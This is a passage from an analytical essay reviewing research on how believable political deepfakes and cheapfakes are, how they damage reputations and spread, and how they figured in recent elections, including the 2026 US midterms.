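The deepfake was the least credible version, but it was the only one that significantly lowered von der Leyen's integrity score compared with the authentic video, by about half a point, or 0.30 standard deviations. The cheapfake and the deepfake both made people more likely to hold the false belief that she discriminates against Muslims, but the shifts were modest. The average Austrian viewer moved from mild disagreement to being unsure, since 4 is the middle of the scale.

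The versions also differed in what von der Leyen appears to say, much as the Pelosi clips did. Hearing her make the claim, rather than only reading it in the caption, probably made the deepfake both more suspicious and more damaging. The researchers also asked about three false claims about the EU in general, such as whether refugees from Christian countries get special benefits, and found no significant differences between the groups. So the fakes affected beliefs about von der Leyen but not about the EU, just as the Pelosi clip affected opinions of Pelosi but not of the riot.

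In an additional analysis, participants with stronger anti-immigration attitudes judged von der Leyen more harshly after the deepfake, although they did not find it more credible. The researchers think this is because the deepfake shows her welcoming Ukrainian refugees. If so, it hurt her with these viewers for a reason that has little to do with the accusation, since people who oppose immigration can object to her welcoming any refugees.

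The team then checked whether credibility explained the false belief. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, and found no sign that any of it passed through credibility. Since the fakes clearly lowered credibility, participants who found the post more credible were at most slightly more or less likely to hold the false belief. That is strange even if a fabrication can persuade people who don't believe it, because someone who is sure a video is authentic ought to be more inclined than a sceptic to accept what the speaker says in it. One possible reason is that the questions did not measure quite what they were meant to.

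### Why fact-checks repaired one reputation and not another

The study of Pelosi and Buma also tested whether corrections help. Some participants read a fact-check immediately after the video that refuted it point by point, in the format professional fact-checkers use. The fact-check made them even less likely to believe the footage was real, but it did not repair the politicians' reputations. A general warning before the video, with tips for spotting fabricated news, had almost no effect on any outcome.

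Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, got a much more encouraging result, with a journalistic fact-check greatly reducing the harm from fake videos and in some cases removing it. The experiment had 2,085 participants and used several fakes, so the findings do not depend on one unusual clip. The videos falsely suggested that a politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Before the fact-check, both deepfakes and cheapfakes damaged people's attitudes to the politician, their emotions and their voting intentions. Text versions did no substantial damage.

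Differences between the politicians may explain much of the disagreement. According to Weikmann and colleagues, the politician in Dan's experiment was fictitious. Participants had no earlier impression of him, so the scandal was almost everything they knew about him, and a fact-check that exposed it as a fabrication left them with no reason to dislike him. They might even have felt sorry for him. Many participants already had opinions about Pelosi and Buma, who were public figures, so a fact-check was only one more piece of information.

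The fabrications also differed in how believable they were. A bribery accusation against an unfamiliar politician is easy to believe, because viewers know nothing that contradicts it and plenty of real politicians have taken bribes. Viewers who believed it and then learned it was false had good reason to revise their opinion. Most people who watched the fabricated video of Pelosi praising the rioters already suspected it was fake, so the fact-check mainly confirmed their suspicion. If their opinion of her had fallen for some reason other than believing the video, the fact-check would do little to restore it.

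On this account, the two results are compatible, and fact-checks undo the part of the damage that comes from believing the fabrication. This reading is reasonable but still a guess, because the experiments differed in too many ways. The wording of the fact-checks could also matter. A correction can explain that the politician never gave the speech, or it can refute the speech's claims point by point, which requires repeating some of them. A better test would use the same fact-check text in all conditions and vary whether the politician is famous and whether the scandal is in character.

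Dan's finding that text did no substantial damage also conflicts with the Warren experiment, in which people who saw the deepfake did not rate her significantly lower than people who read about the same scandal. This may again be because Dan's politician was fictitious and Warren is famous. A few sentences about an unknown man's affair are weak evidence, and a video seems much stronger. People who have followed Warren for years probably have a settled opinion of her that neither format changes much.

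### How a doubted fake could do damage

The simplest explanation is that many people who doubt a fake do not fully reject it, which average scores do not show. In the Pelosi experiment, nearly half of the people who questioned an implausible clip were not sure that it was fake. Suppose a voter would lower Calder's rating by 50 points on a 100-point scale if she really had led a séance in the Senate. If the voter thinks there is a 20% chance that the clip is genuine, it is sensible to lower the rating by about 10 points (0.2 × 50). The clip damages Calder even though the voter does not believe it in the ordinary sense, but the amount of damage still depends on how likely the clip seems to be genuine.

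Partial doubt explains the lower ratings in all of these experiments. If the 2024 study were the only one, I would guess that partial doubt accounted for most of the effect.

It fits the study of Pelosi and Buma less well. If people's opinions tracked how likely they thought the clip was to be real, the fact-check should have repaired some of the damage, because it made the clip seem less likely to be real. A second viewing should have added no damage, because it did not make the clip seem more likely to be real. The lack of a detectable repair is not decisive, because few participants may have believed the clip much before the fact-check, and any repair could have been too small to detect. The effect of the second viewing is harder to reconcile with this explanation, though it appeared only among the Americans.

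Another possibility is that the clip leaves an impression that remains even after viewers judge it to be fake. Weikmann and colleagues draw on memory research, which finds that people often remember what they saw and heard better than where it came from, and that even badly doctored photographs can lead them to misremember events. People also form beliefs from television drama they know is invented. After watching the clip of Pelosi cheering on the rioters, a viewer may feel uneasy the next time she appears, without ever believing the clip was genuine. This would explain why repetition made things worse and why the fact-check did not help.

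Weikmann and colleagues also mention the sleeper effect, in which a message that people first reject becomes more persuasive later because they forget why they rejected it. The evidence so far is against it, since the damage to Pelosi and Buma should have held steady or grown between surveys but mostly disappeared. A few days may be too short for people to forget that a clip was fake, but the impression itself seems to fade quickly unless they see the clip again, as they might many times during a campaign.

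The way the questions were asked could also have produced some of these results. Participants who watch a politician say something awful and then immediately rate her honesty may guess what the researchers are looking for, or rate the woman in the video instead of the real politician. The von der Leyen experiment also compared the fakes with an authentic clip rather than with no clip, so hearing her speak warmly about Christian values and peace may have raised the comparison group's ratings. In addition, its question about the false belief resembled an earlier one that checked whether participants had noticed the claim in the post. The researchers put the later question at the end, among other false statements, to reduce this problem, but some people may still have reported what the video contained instead of what they thought was true. That would also explain why credibility made so little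 difference.

Artifacts of this kind should produce a sharp drop right after the video and little afterwards, roughly as happened to Pelosi and Buma. But ordinary persuasion fades too, so this pattern fits both explanations. A study could help separate them by asking about the politician a few days later, in a survey that seems unrelated to the video, and reporting results separately for people who had been certain it was fake.

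In the Irish experiment, more than three quarters of the participants identified the fabricated story, yet some versions of it reduced their willingness to vote for Simon Harris. This may not mean that the story influenced people who disbelieved it. As Hedrih describes the procedure, participants gave their political opinions right after each story, and the researchers asked which stories were false only at the end. Some people may therefore have believed the story when they rated Harris and become suspicious later.

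Partial doubt probably accounts for much of the damage, and lingering impressions are the best available explanation for the rest. The evidence for lingering impressions depends heavily on one study of two politicians, and nobody has measured such an impression directly.

### Policy views and ordinary false claims

Fakes that discredit a politician seem to do little to change people's views on policy. Arguments and factual claims can change those views, even when the speaker is not famous. The Utah Valley University experiment by Amacher and colleagues tested this with its videos about an invented housing initiative, an issue the researchers chose because it was unlikely to stir strong emotions. They told participants the study was about how people form opinions from short videos, and mentioned deepfakes only after measuring changes in opinion.

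People who saw an AI-generated video changed their answers about as much as those who saw a real one, with no statistically significant difference. They also rated the speakers as equally trustworthy, knowledgeable and persuasive. Of those who saw an AI-generated video, 16.4% correctly identified it. People who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better at classifying videos than people who knew nothing about them (40.5% compared with 41.9%).

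The experiment cannot show whether belief mattered. About half of the 632 participants saw an AI-generated video, and only around 50 of them recognized it as one, too few for a useful comparison with the rest. Since everyone watched a video, "as effective as real media" could also mean that neither kind persuaded many people. Belief that a video is authentic may matter less here, because an argument for housing assistance is equally good or bad whether a person or a computer delivers it, unlike a confession by Calder, which is worthless if it is fabricated.

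*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with text that does have a proper comparison group. Its three studies tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model that tried to persuade them. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well be more persuasive.

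A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points, and a single 200-word message it had written moved them by about 7. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. That effect was much more durable than the damage to Pelosi and Buma, although the two experiments measured different things.

Providing a lot of facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies the researchers gave the models, which included storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a model simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. That estimate comes from comparing the strategies, and the correlation behind it is uncertain (0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99), but the training methods that made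 models more persuasive also tended to make them produce more claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 of these claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This does not establish that the false claims did the persuading. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. A model that has to produce so many facts for one side of an argument may run out of accurate ones and start making errors. In that case, accurate claims might have persuaded people just as well. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare conversations with the same number of claims but different shares of false ones.

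Plausible fabrications probably do need to be believed to change opinions. A reader who rejects a made-up statistic about hospital waiting times has no reason to change their mind about health spending. The statistic also doesn't leave them with a picture of a politician saying something shameful, as a sensational fabrication might. Readers are unlikely to suspect a false figure in a paragraph of accurate ones, since most don't know the real figure.

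## Which fabrications people share

A voter who sends six friends the clip of Senator Calder's séance because it made her laugh has helped it spread, whether or not she thinks it is real. People share things to amuse a friend, warn a relative, annoy the other side or ask whether something is true, and only some of these reasons require belief. Experiments with news headlines suggest that belief plays a smaller part in sharing than one might expect. Social media data are harder to interpret because most of them cover posts already flagged as misleading.

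### Interesting if true

People may share news they doubt because it would matter a great deal if it were true. *If this account is true it is most enormously wonderful* (Altay, de Araujo and Mercier, 2020) calls this "interestingness-if-true". It compares a true but dull piece of news, that a pigeon attacked somebody's plants, with the false story that China released COVID-19 as a bioweapon. Nearly everyone would believe the pigeon story, but hardly anyone would bother to repeat it. If the bioweapon story were true, it might lead to a world war, so people who give it even a small chance of being true have a reason to share it.

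Two of the Calder fakes show how a less believed clip can spread more. Suppose that a viewer's urge to share a clip is the chance that it is real multiplied by how interesting it would be if it were, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Fake | Chance that it is real | Interest if real | Urge to share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calder announces a subsidy rate half a point below the true one | 70% | 10 | 7 |
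| Calder leads a séance on the Senate floor | 15% | 90 | 13.5 |

The viewer is more than four times as likely to believe the subsidy clip as the séance, but has almost twice the urge to share the séance. That urge stays stronger unless the viewer puts the séance's chance of being real below about 8% (7 ÷ 90). A farmer might give the subsidy clip an interest of 80, and would then have a much stronger urge to share it than the séance. A mundane fake can therefore spread well among the few people it concerns.

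In two experiments, Altay and colleagues asked 600 online participants how accurate they found true and fake news stories, how interesting the stories would be if true, and how willing they would be to share them. Participants were more willing to share stories they found accurate and stories they found interesting if true. They rated the fake stories as much less accurate than the true ones but more interesting if true. Overall they still preferred to share true news, so the fake stories' greater interest only partly offset their lower perceived accuracy.

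The experiments do not show that people multiply the two ratings as in the table. The same participants gave all the ratings, so someone who already wanted to share a story may have called it interesting to justify the choice. Multiplying the ratings also gives a score of zero to a clip the viewer knows is fake, although people share many such clips as jokes.

### Judging accuracy and choosing to share

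In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) measured the gap between belief and sharing more directly. They showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines from social media, each with its picture and opening sentence. Half were true and half were entirely false, and half suited Democrats and half suited Republicans. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and the others said whether they would consider sharing it.

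| Difference between headlines | Effect on calling it accurate | Effect on considering sharing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True instead of false | 55.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Suits the participant's party instead of the other one | 10.1 points | 19.3 points |

Participants could tell true headlines from false ones fairly well, but this made little difference to what they would share. One sensational false headline claimed that over 500 members of a "migrant caravan" had been caught with suicide vests. 15.7% of Republicans called it accurate, but 51.1% would have considered sharing it.

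Pennycook and colleagues considered three explanations for why people share false headlines. People may wrongly think the headlines are true (confusion), care more about their party than about accuracy (preference), or care about accuracy but not think about it while scrolling (inattention). In a further experiment with 710 participants, the researchers asked some of them to judge each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. They attributed any resulting fall in sharing to inattention. When participants still wanted to share a false headline, the researchers attributed this to confusion if the participants had just called it accurate and to preference if they had called it inaccurate. By this method, inattention explained 51.2% of the willingness to share false headlines, confusion 33.1% and preference 15.8%.

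This weakens the explanation by Altay and colleagues, who doubt that people mostly share false news by mistake. Someone who thinks that the séance is probably fake but too extraordinary not to mention would belong to the smallest group, the 15.8%. That figure may be too low, however, because it is awkward to tell a researcher that you would share a headline seconds after saying it is false, and people don't have to do that on a real feed.

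The same research suggests that inattention to accuracy increases sharing most for implausible stories. In three of the experiments, some participants first rated the accuracy of one unrelated, non-political headline. In the first two, this made them less willing to share false headlines but did not affect true ones, and in all three it reduced sharing most for the headlines that people found least accurate. A prompt to think about accuracy should therefore reduce sharing of the séance story more than sharing of the subsidy clip, because most viewers would find no reason to doubt the clip even if they thought about it. Pennycook and colleagues also privately messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to two untrustworthy news sites, asking them to rate the accuracy of a headline. The users then shared news from somewhat better sources.

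In the experiment reported in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, participants were less willing to share images they recognized as deepfakes than images they took for real. Three kinds of training made them even less willing to share the deepfakes they recognized, but this effect was gone two weeks later.

### Outrage

Some content spreads because it makes people angry. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) define outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust at something that seems morally wrong. In one experiment they showed 730 Americans 20 headlines that fact-checkers had found true or false, some chosen to provoke a lot of outrage and others little. Participants were more willing to share the outrageous headlines, and about equally willing to share true and false ones. Another 745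 people rated the accuracy of headlines and could tell true from false. Outrage had no detectable effect on this ability, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

The researchers also examined more than a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets from 2017 and 2020–21. Links to low-quality news sites drew more angry reactions than links to trustworthy ones, and on both platforms posts that provoked more outrage also got more shares. On Facebook, links with more angry reactions also had more shares from people who had never opened them. Other emotional reactions showed a similar pattern, so it may not be specific to outrage. These platform results are also based on the quality of the site rather than the individual article, and a low-quality site can publish a true story.

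McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that outrage gives people an excuse for sharing false stories. Someone caught sharing a false scandal can say they only meant it was "outrageous if true", which lets them look principled and still claim to care about facts.

Outrage does not particularly help implausible fakes spread. The plausible video of a drunk Calder screaming at a waiter would anger many people, and her pledge to abolish crop subsidies would infuriate farmers, but many would find the séance funny. Surprise may help the séance more. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes a study of over 125,000 news stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, in which false stories spread faster and further than true ones and provoked more surprise, fear and disgust.

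### AI-generated posts on X

Headline experiments measure what people say they would share. To study what people actually share, researchers have used Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that lets volunteers add an explanation to a post they consider misleading. Everybody on X can see a note once enough volunteers with different viewpoints have rated it helpful.

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts that had received a helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model, Gemma 3, to classify whether the text of each note indicated that the post contained AI-generated content, and it flagged 6,024 posts (7.3%). They then used the same model to classify every post by topic and rate its believability and potential harm, based on the post's text and pictures.

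| | AI-generated posts | Other misleading posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| About health | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| Low harm | 38.1% | 27.6% |
| Average reposts | 1,621 | 1,387 |
| Average likes | 14,320 | 9,688 |

The AI-generated posts were less believable and less harmful than other misleading posts, but more popular. They came from accounts with fewer followers on average, so follower counts do not explain their popularity. When the researchers adjusted for the accounts and the content ratings, AI-generated posts still got 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more views.

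Posts that the model rated medium or high in believability got fewer likes and views than those it rated low, and medium ones also got fewer reposts. This may not mean that outlandish fakes spread better, because the researchers had told the model that every post was misleading, which people scrolling through X did not know. The model may have given a low rating to posts that would have fooled many of them. Human coders agreed with the model 83% of the time when they chose the more believable of two posts, the lowest agreement for any rating.

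An earlier study of the same platform found the opposite. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts*, analyzed 13,732 misleading tweets from the pilot version of Community Notes, whose volunteers marked whether each tweet was believable. They adjusted for the author's account and other factors, and found that tweets marked believable got 217% more retweets, while tweets the volunteers considered harmful got 41% fewer.

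The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. The volunteers called 94.2% of the tweets believable, while the model in the later study rated more than 60% of posts low in believability. Volunteers may also have called a tweet believable because they saw that it had, say, 20,000 retweets and concluded that people believed it, in which case popularity produced the rating instead of the other way round. When seven other people rated 150 of the tweets on a five-point scale, those the volunteers had called believable averaged 3.61 and the rest 3.25, a small difference given that the believable ones had three times as many retweets. Neither study is good evidence that plausibility helps or hurts a post's spread.

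A later and larger collection compares AI-generated media with older techniques. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, gathered about 66,000 Community Notes on image posts and 86,000 on video posts. They sorted them into real media with a false description, edited media and AI-generated media, much like the distinction between decontextualized footage, cheapfakes and deepfakes. They counted a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies together put it in the top 1% for that month, separately for images and video. Their measure of attention, the virality share, is:

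virality share = the category's share of viral posts ÷ the category's share of all posts

A value of 1 means that a category goes viral as often as its numbers would predict. The averages over all months were:

| | Images | Video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Real, with a false description | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In a month with 2,000 image posts, roughly the average for this collection, the top 1% that count as viral would be 20 posts. About 16% of all the posts, or 320, would be AI-generated, and a proportional share of the viral ones would be about three. A virality share of 1.56 means that 1.56% of the AI-generated images go viral, which is five. The advantage is real but small in absolute terms. One more or one fewer viral AI image would change that month's figure by about 0.3, and the figures did fluctuate a lot. For video, AI-generated posts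 were only a little ahead of edited ones.

The virality share also measures liking more than sharing. In the collection used by Drolsbach and colleagues, the average post had about seven likes for every repost, so whether a post counts as viral here probably depends mostly on likes. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts drew more likes relative to reposts and replies than misdescribed real media did. In the simple averages of Drolsbach and colleagues, AI-generated posts likewise had 48% more likes but only 17% more reposts. Likes can still increase a post's reach, because X uses them to choose what to show people, but AI-generated posts seem to have only a modest advantage in deliberate sharing.

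### What these posts can and cannot show

A post enters either collection only after somebody has doubted it and written a note. The subsidy clip, which gives a rate half a point too low, might never be seen by anyone who knows the real rate, and so might never get a note.

Suppose that X carries 100 outlandish fakes and 100 mundane ones, each with 1,000 reposts, and that volunteers write notes on 60 of the outlandish ones and five of the mundane ones. A researcher who counts only posts with notes will find 60,000 reposts for the outlandish fakes and 5,000 for the mundane ones, although the true totals are equal. The average per post will still be correct, because the five mundane fakes are typical. But if reposts varied, and mundane fakes got notes only when they had spread far enough to reach an expert, the average would make mundane fakes look more viral than they are. The missing posts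 could therefore distort the comparison in either direction, and a researcher can't tell which from the notes alone.

Volunteers seem to be selective about which posts they check. *Request a Note* (2025) finds that they concentrate on posts that look more misleading than those X users ask to have checked, and that they may prefer posts that are easier to assess. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) finds that volunteers also pick different targets from people who reply to posts with links to the fact-checking site Snopes. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated images received their first note after a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for misdescribed real ones. This extra time to spread may explain some of the AI images' greater popularity.

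Drolsbach and colleagues identified AI content from what the notes said, so they may have misclassified some posts. About 40% of the notes on images that Chrysidis and colleagues classed as AI-generated did not explicitly mention AI. If many such posts ended up in the comparison group, the true difference between the two groups could be larger than 16%.

Livernoche and colleagues used detection software rather than Community Notes to find AI images in Canadian election posts, and the posts with AI images got fewer views on X than other posts with images. This is compatible with the results from Community Notes, because the comparison group consisted of ordinary election images, most of them presumably not misleading. But it does mean that being AI-generated does not make a post popular in general. Chrysidis and colleagues also compare AI posts with a small and unusual group. *Prevalence,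 Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 12% of the images in posts about the 2024 American election were AI-generated, or more than 250,000 images in three months. The two-year collection of Drolsbach and colleagues has about 6,000 AI-generated posts on all subjects.

In the Canadian data, AI images that mimicked real photographs or news got more views than defamatory or hateful ones, though fewer than harmless or non-political ones. This is some evidence against the idea that the most outrageous fakes spread furthest, but it shows an advantage for realism more than for plausibility. The detector also missed about a fifth of AI images in a test on similar posts. If these were the most realistic ones, the sample leaves out some of the fakes that matter most.

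Engagement figures include people who were not fooled. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* quotes a commenter who wrote "It's obviously fake". A reply like that adds one to the engagement score that Chrysidis and colleagues use, just as an admiring reply does. A repost may include a mocking comment, and a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen.

An AI-generated post need not be shocking. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that reporting on AI in elections concentrates on deepfakes and extreme cases and neglects routine uses. Among posts with notes, real riot footage captioned with the wrong city could be far more sensational than an AI picture of a politician with a puppy. Drolsbach and colleagues estimate a single AI effect across all subjects, and most of the AI-generated posts in their sample are not about politics.

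Results from X may not carry over to other platforms. In a small sample, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) found more AI-generated disinformation on Facebook but more viral posts on X.

A better test would start with AI images of politicians that a detector had found, as in the Canadian study. People who do not know which images are fake would rate how likely each event is and how shocking it would be. Researchers could then compare how often plausible and implausible images were reposted when the images were equally shocking and came from accounts of similar size. This test would miss fakes that fool the detector, and it would not show whether people believed the images they reposted.

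## What circulated in elections, and with what effect

Most of the AI fakes that researchers have collected from elections are too strange to pass for real footage. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sorts 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential race by realism and by whether they flatter or attack the politician shown. The fakes came from a Purdue University laboratory's database of political deepfakes.

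| | Flattering | Attacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Unrealistic | 43.5% | 34.8% |

A realistic flattering fake might show a candidate giving a stirring speech that never took place, and a realistic attack might show an affair or an illegal deal. The unrealistic fakes, 78.3% of the total, cast candidates as superheroes or angels and their opponents as film villains. Several tried to rally support for Donald Trump with P'Nut, a squirrel that had an Instagram following and had been put down by animal control officers. Wack and colleagues conclude that most of the fakes were not meant to mislead. They also found that people using newer AI tools were no more likely to make realistic attacks than people using older editing techniques.

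The percentages fit 69 fakes (8 realistic attacks, 7 realistic flattering fakes, 24 unrealistic attacks and 30 unrealistic flattering fakes) better than 70, so one probably went unclassified. Eight realistic attacks are not many to generalize from. Even if the database were a random sample of everything that circulated, their true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 21%.

"Realistic" here covers both how the picture looks and whether the event could have happened. A flawless video of a president as a Jedi knight counts as unrealistic, so the categories are closer to plausibility than to visual realism.

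### Believable fakes just before a vote

The fakes that caused the most alarm were of the rarer, believable kind and appeared within days of a vote. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both denied the conversation took place, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. In another fake recording from the same campaign, Šimečka seemed to propose raising the price of beer.

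One of the two recordings was about a sensational crime and the other about a dull but unpopular policy, and both were plausible enough to worry his party. Listeners couldn't check what a politician had said in private, and there was no picture that might have revealed the fake. Slovak law also requires a period of silence before the vote, which made a public rebuttal harder. It is uncertain how many people heard the recordings, since they spread partly through messaging apps.

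Šimečka's party finished about five percentage points behind Smer, the party of Robert Fico, and some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik were sceptical in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024). They point to older causes, such as pro-Russian sentiment and low trust in institutions, and to politicians who spread disinformation themselves. No survey measured how many voters changed their minds because of the recording.

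In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received phone calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The request was odd, because voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November, but recorded messages from politicians are common just before a vote. State investigators estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls went out. The American Prospect says the robocall had limited impact. Biden won as a write-in candidate by more than 50,000 votes, so the calls did not change the winner. It is not known how many people stayed home because of them.

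The third case comes from the Irish presidential election of October 2025. Days before the vote, a fake video bulletin imitating the public broadcaster RTÉ and its journalists announced that the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. Another candidate, Jim Gavin, had withdrawn earlier that month, so a second withdrawal was easy to imagine, but anyone could find out within a minute that the story was false by checking another news source. Tens of thousands of people may have come across the video on Facebook in the hours before Meta removed it. Connolly won with about 63% of the vote.

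The New Hampshire and Irish fakes gave voters false information about when to vote or who was standing, and were not meant to change anyone's opinion of a candidate. A fake like this works only on people who believe it, whereas the clip of Pelosi praising rioters hurt her reputation among viewers who mostly doubted it. Even an extremely dull fake about voting can cause someone to lose their vote.

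### The American midterms of 2026

Spending on AI-generated ads in American elections rose sharply between 2024 and 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. In May 2026 the group counted 33 AI-generated ads worth about $20 million. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September. By 11 October the totals were 220 ads and more than $137 million. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported a higher total from the journalism institute Poynter.

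Republican candidates and groups accounted for 81% of the ads that used AI and 88% of the spending on them in the October count. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI-generated ads because their party's leaders had praised the technology. Most of the ads did not disclose that they used AI.

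Even $187 million would be less than 3% of political ad spending for the whole cycle, which had passed $7 billion by 29 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The count of AI ads also covers any ad made at least partly with AI, including some that used it only to replace stock footage, for example of a handshake, and fabricated nothing about a politician.

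Many of the ads were obvious fictions. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes ads in which Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman and Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California, appeared as a gladiator. In Georgia, an ad for Burt Jones showed his opponent Rick Jackson shovelling money into a furnace and inflating a hot-air balloon with his breath. *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (Axios, 2026) lists several more such ads.

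Others were staged scenes with lifelike people. A Republican group's ad showed Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, as the guest who won't leave a birthday party, stabbing at the leftover cake and pocketing a noisemaker. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes the figure as extremely human-looking. The ad is highly realistic, but viewers can easily tell from the narrator and the punchline that it is a skit, much like older ads that used actors.

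A third group of fabrications was less sensational and easier to believe. Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat who ran in the Texas Senate primary, used AI to enlarge the crowd in one of her ads, according to Axios. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Republican ads placed their opponents beside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Such pairings are plausible because politicians of the same party do appear together, and few voters could say whether a particular meeting took place.

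### James Talarico's words

The Texas Senate race is useful for comparison because several groups made fakes of the same person but treated his words differently. James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator, ran against Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general.

In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a video in which an AI-generated Talarico read out posts that the real Talarico had written on X years earlier (Tuquero, 2026, *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*). The American Prospect adds that the video carried a tiny "AI Generated" notice in the bottom right-hand corner. The Slop, an anonymous news digest, reports that the fake Talarico also praised the posts in remarks the real one never made.

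This video was highly plausible, since nothing in the posts could contradict what voters knew about their author. Viewers who were fooled would have correctly learned that Talarico wrote the posts, but they would also have wrongly believed that he had recently chosen to recite them on camera, and perhaps that he was proud of them. A fact-checker can say that the performance is fake, but Talarico can't disown the posts. No estimate of the video's reach or effect seems to exist.

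In June, the conservative group Citizens for Sanity published six ads with invented material. In one, Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about giving children hormones and "changing the gender of all your offspring". In another, he is a dishevelled preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary" around his neck. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports six-figure spending on the campaign that included the singing ad. The ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so fewer people than that saw the ads on Facebook, but the ads also ran on X.

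Hardly anyone would think that Talarico had really put on the dress, but the claim in the lyrics is easier to believe. Talarico said in an interview that month that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors, though in 2023 he had spoken of loving the transgender children who came to the state capitol to "advocate for their humanity". A voter who remembered the 2023 remark and did not know he opposed the surgery could easily laugh at the video and come away thinking that it mocked his actual policy.

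An ad's scene and its claim can differ in plausibility. Most deepfake experiments measure whether people believe the footage is authentic, and the singing ad would do very badly on that measure. Nobody appears to have asked Texans whether they believed its claim about Talarico's position, but it might do much better on that question, just as the von der Leyen fakes spread a false belief despite their low credibility.

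Another ad in the series starts from a half-truth. Talarico had said the southern border should be like a porch, with a big welcome mat but also a locked door. The ad shows him rolling out a mat before a group of cheering men with tattoos and guns, and leaves out the locked door. Paxton and other critics had already been quoting only the welcome-mat part of the remark, without using AI.

Paxton's own ad came later in the summer and mixed the two methods. It showed a realistic Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon while delivering a monologue on God and gender. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated, while Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that it combined real remarks, removed some of their context and altered some of the wording. Both accounts can be right, because Talarico had said much of it but never gave that speech. Of the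 three, this is probably the hardest for a viewer to sort out, because anyone who looked it up would find that some of it was real.

Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Walker that Paxton might have done better to present the real quotes without AI, because voters of both parties distrust it. A study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, offers some support. Voters became more sceptical of the message when researchers added AI disclaimers to a mixture of real and fake videos. But most of the 2026 ads carried no disclaimer, so this effect could have weakened only a minority of them.

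### Fakes that nobody counts

Wack and colleagues and the Wesleyan project could both count only what somebody had noticed. The Wesleyan researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and had their own staff look for AI visuals. Michael Franz, another of the project's directors, gave one example of an obvious deepfake, an ad in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate for governor of Maine on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. "We miss less obvious uses of AI," he says in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*.

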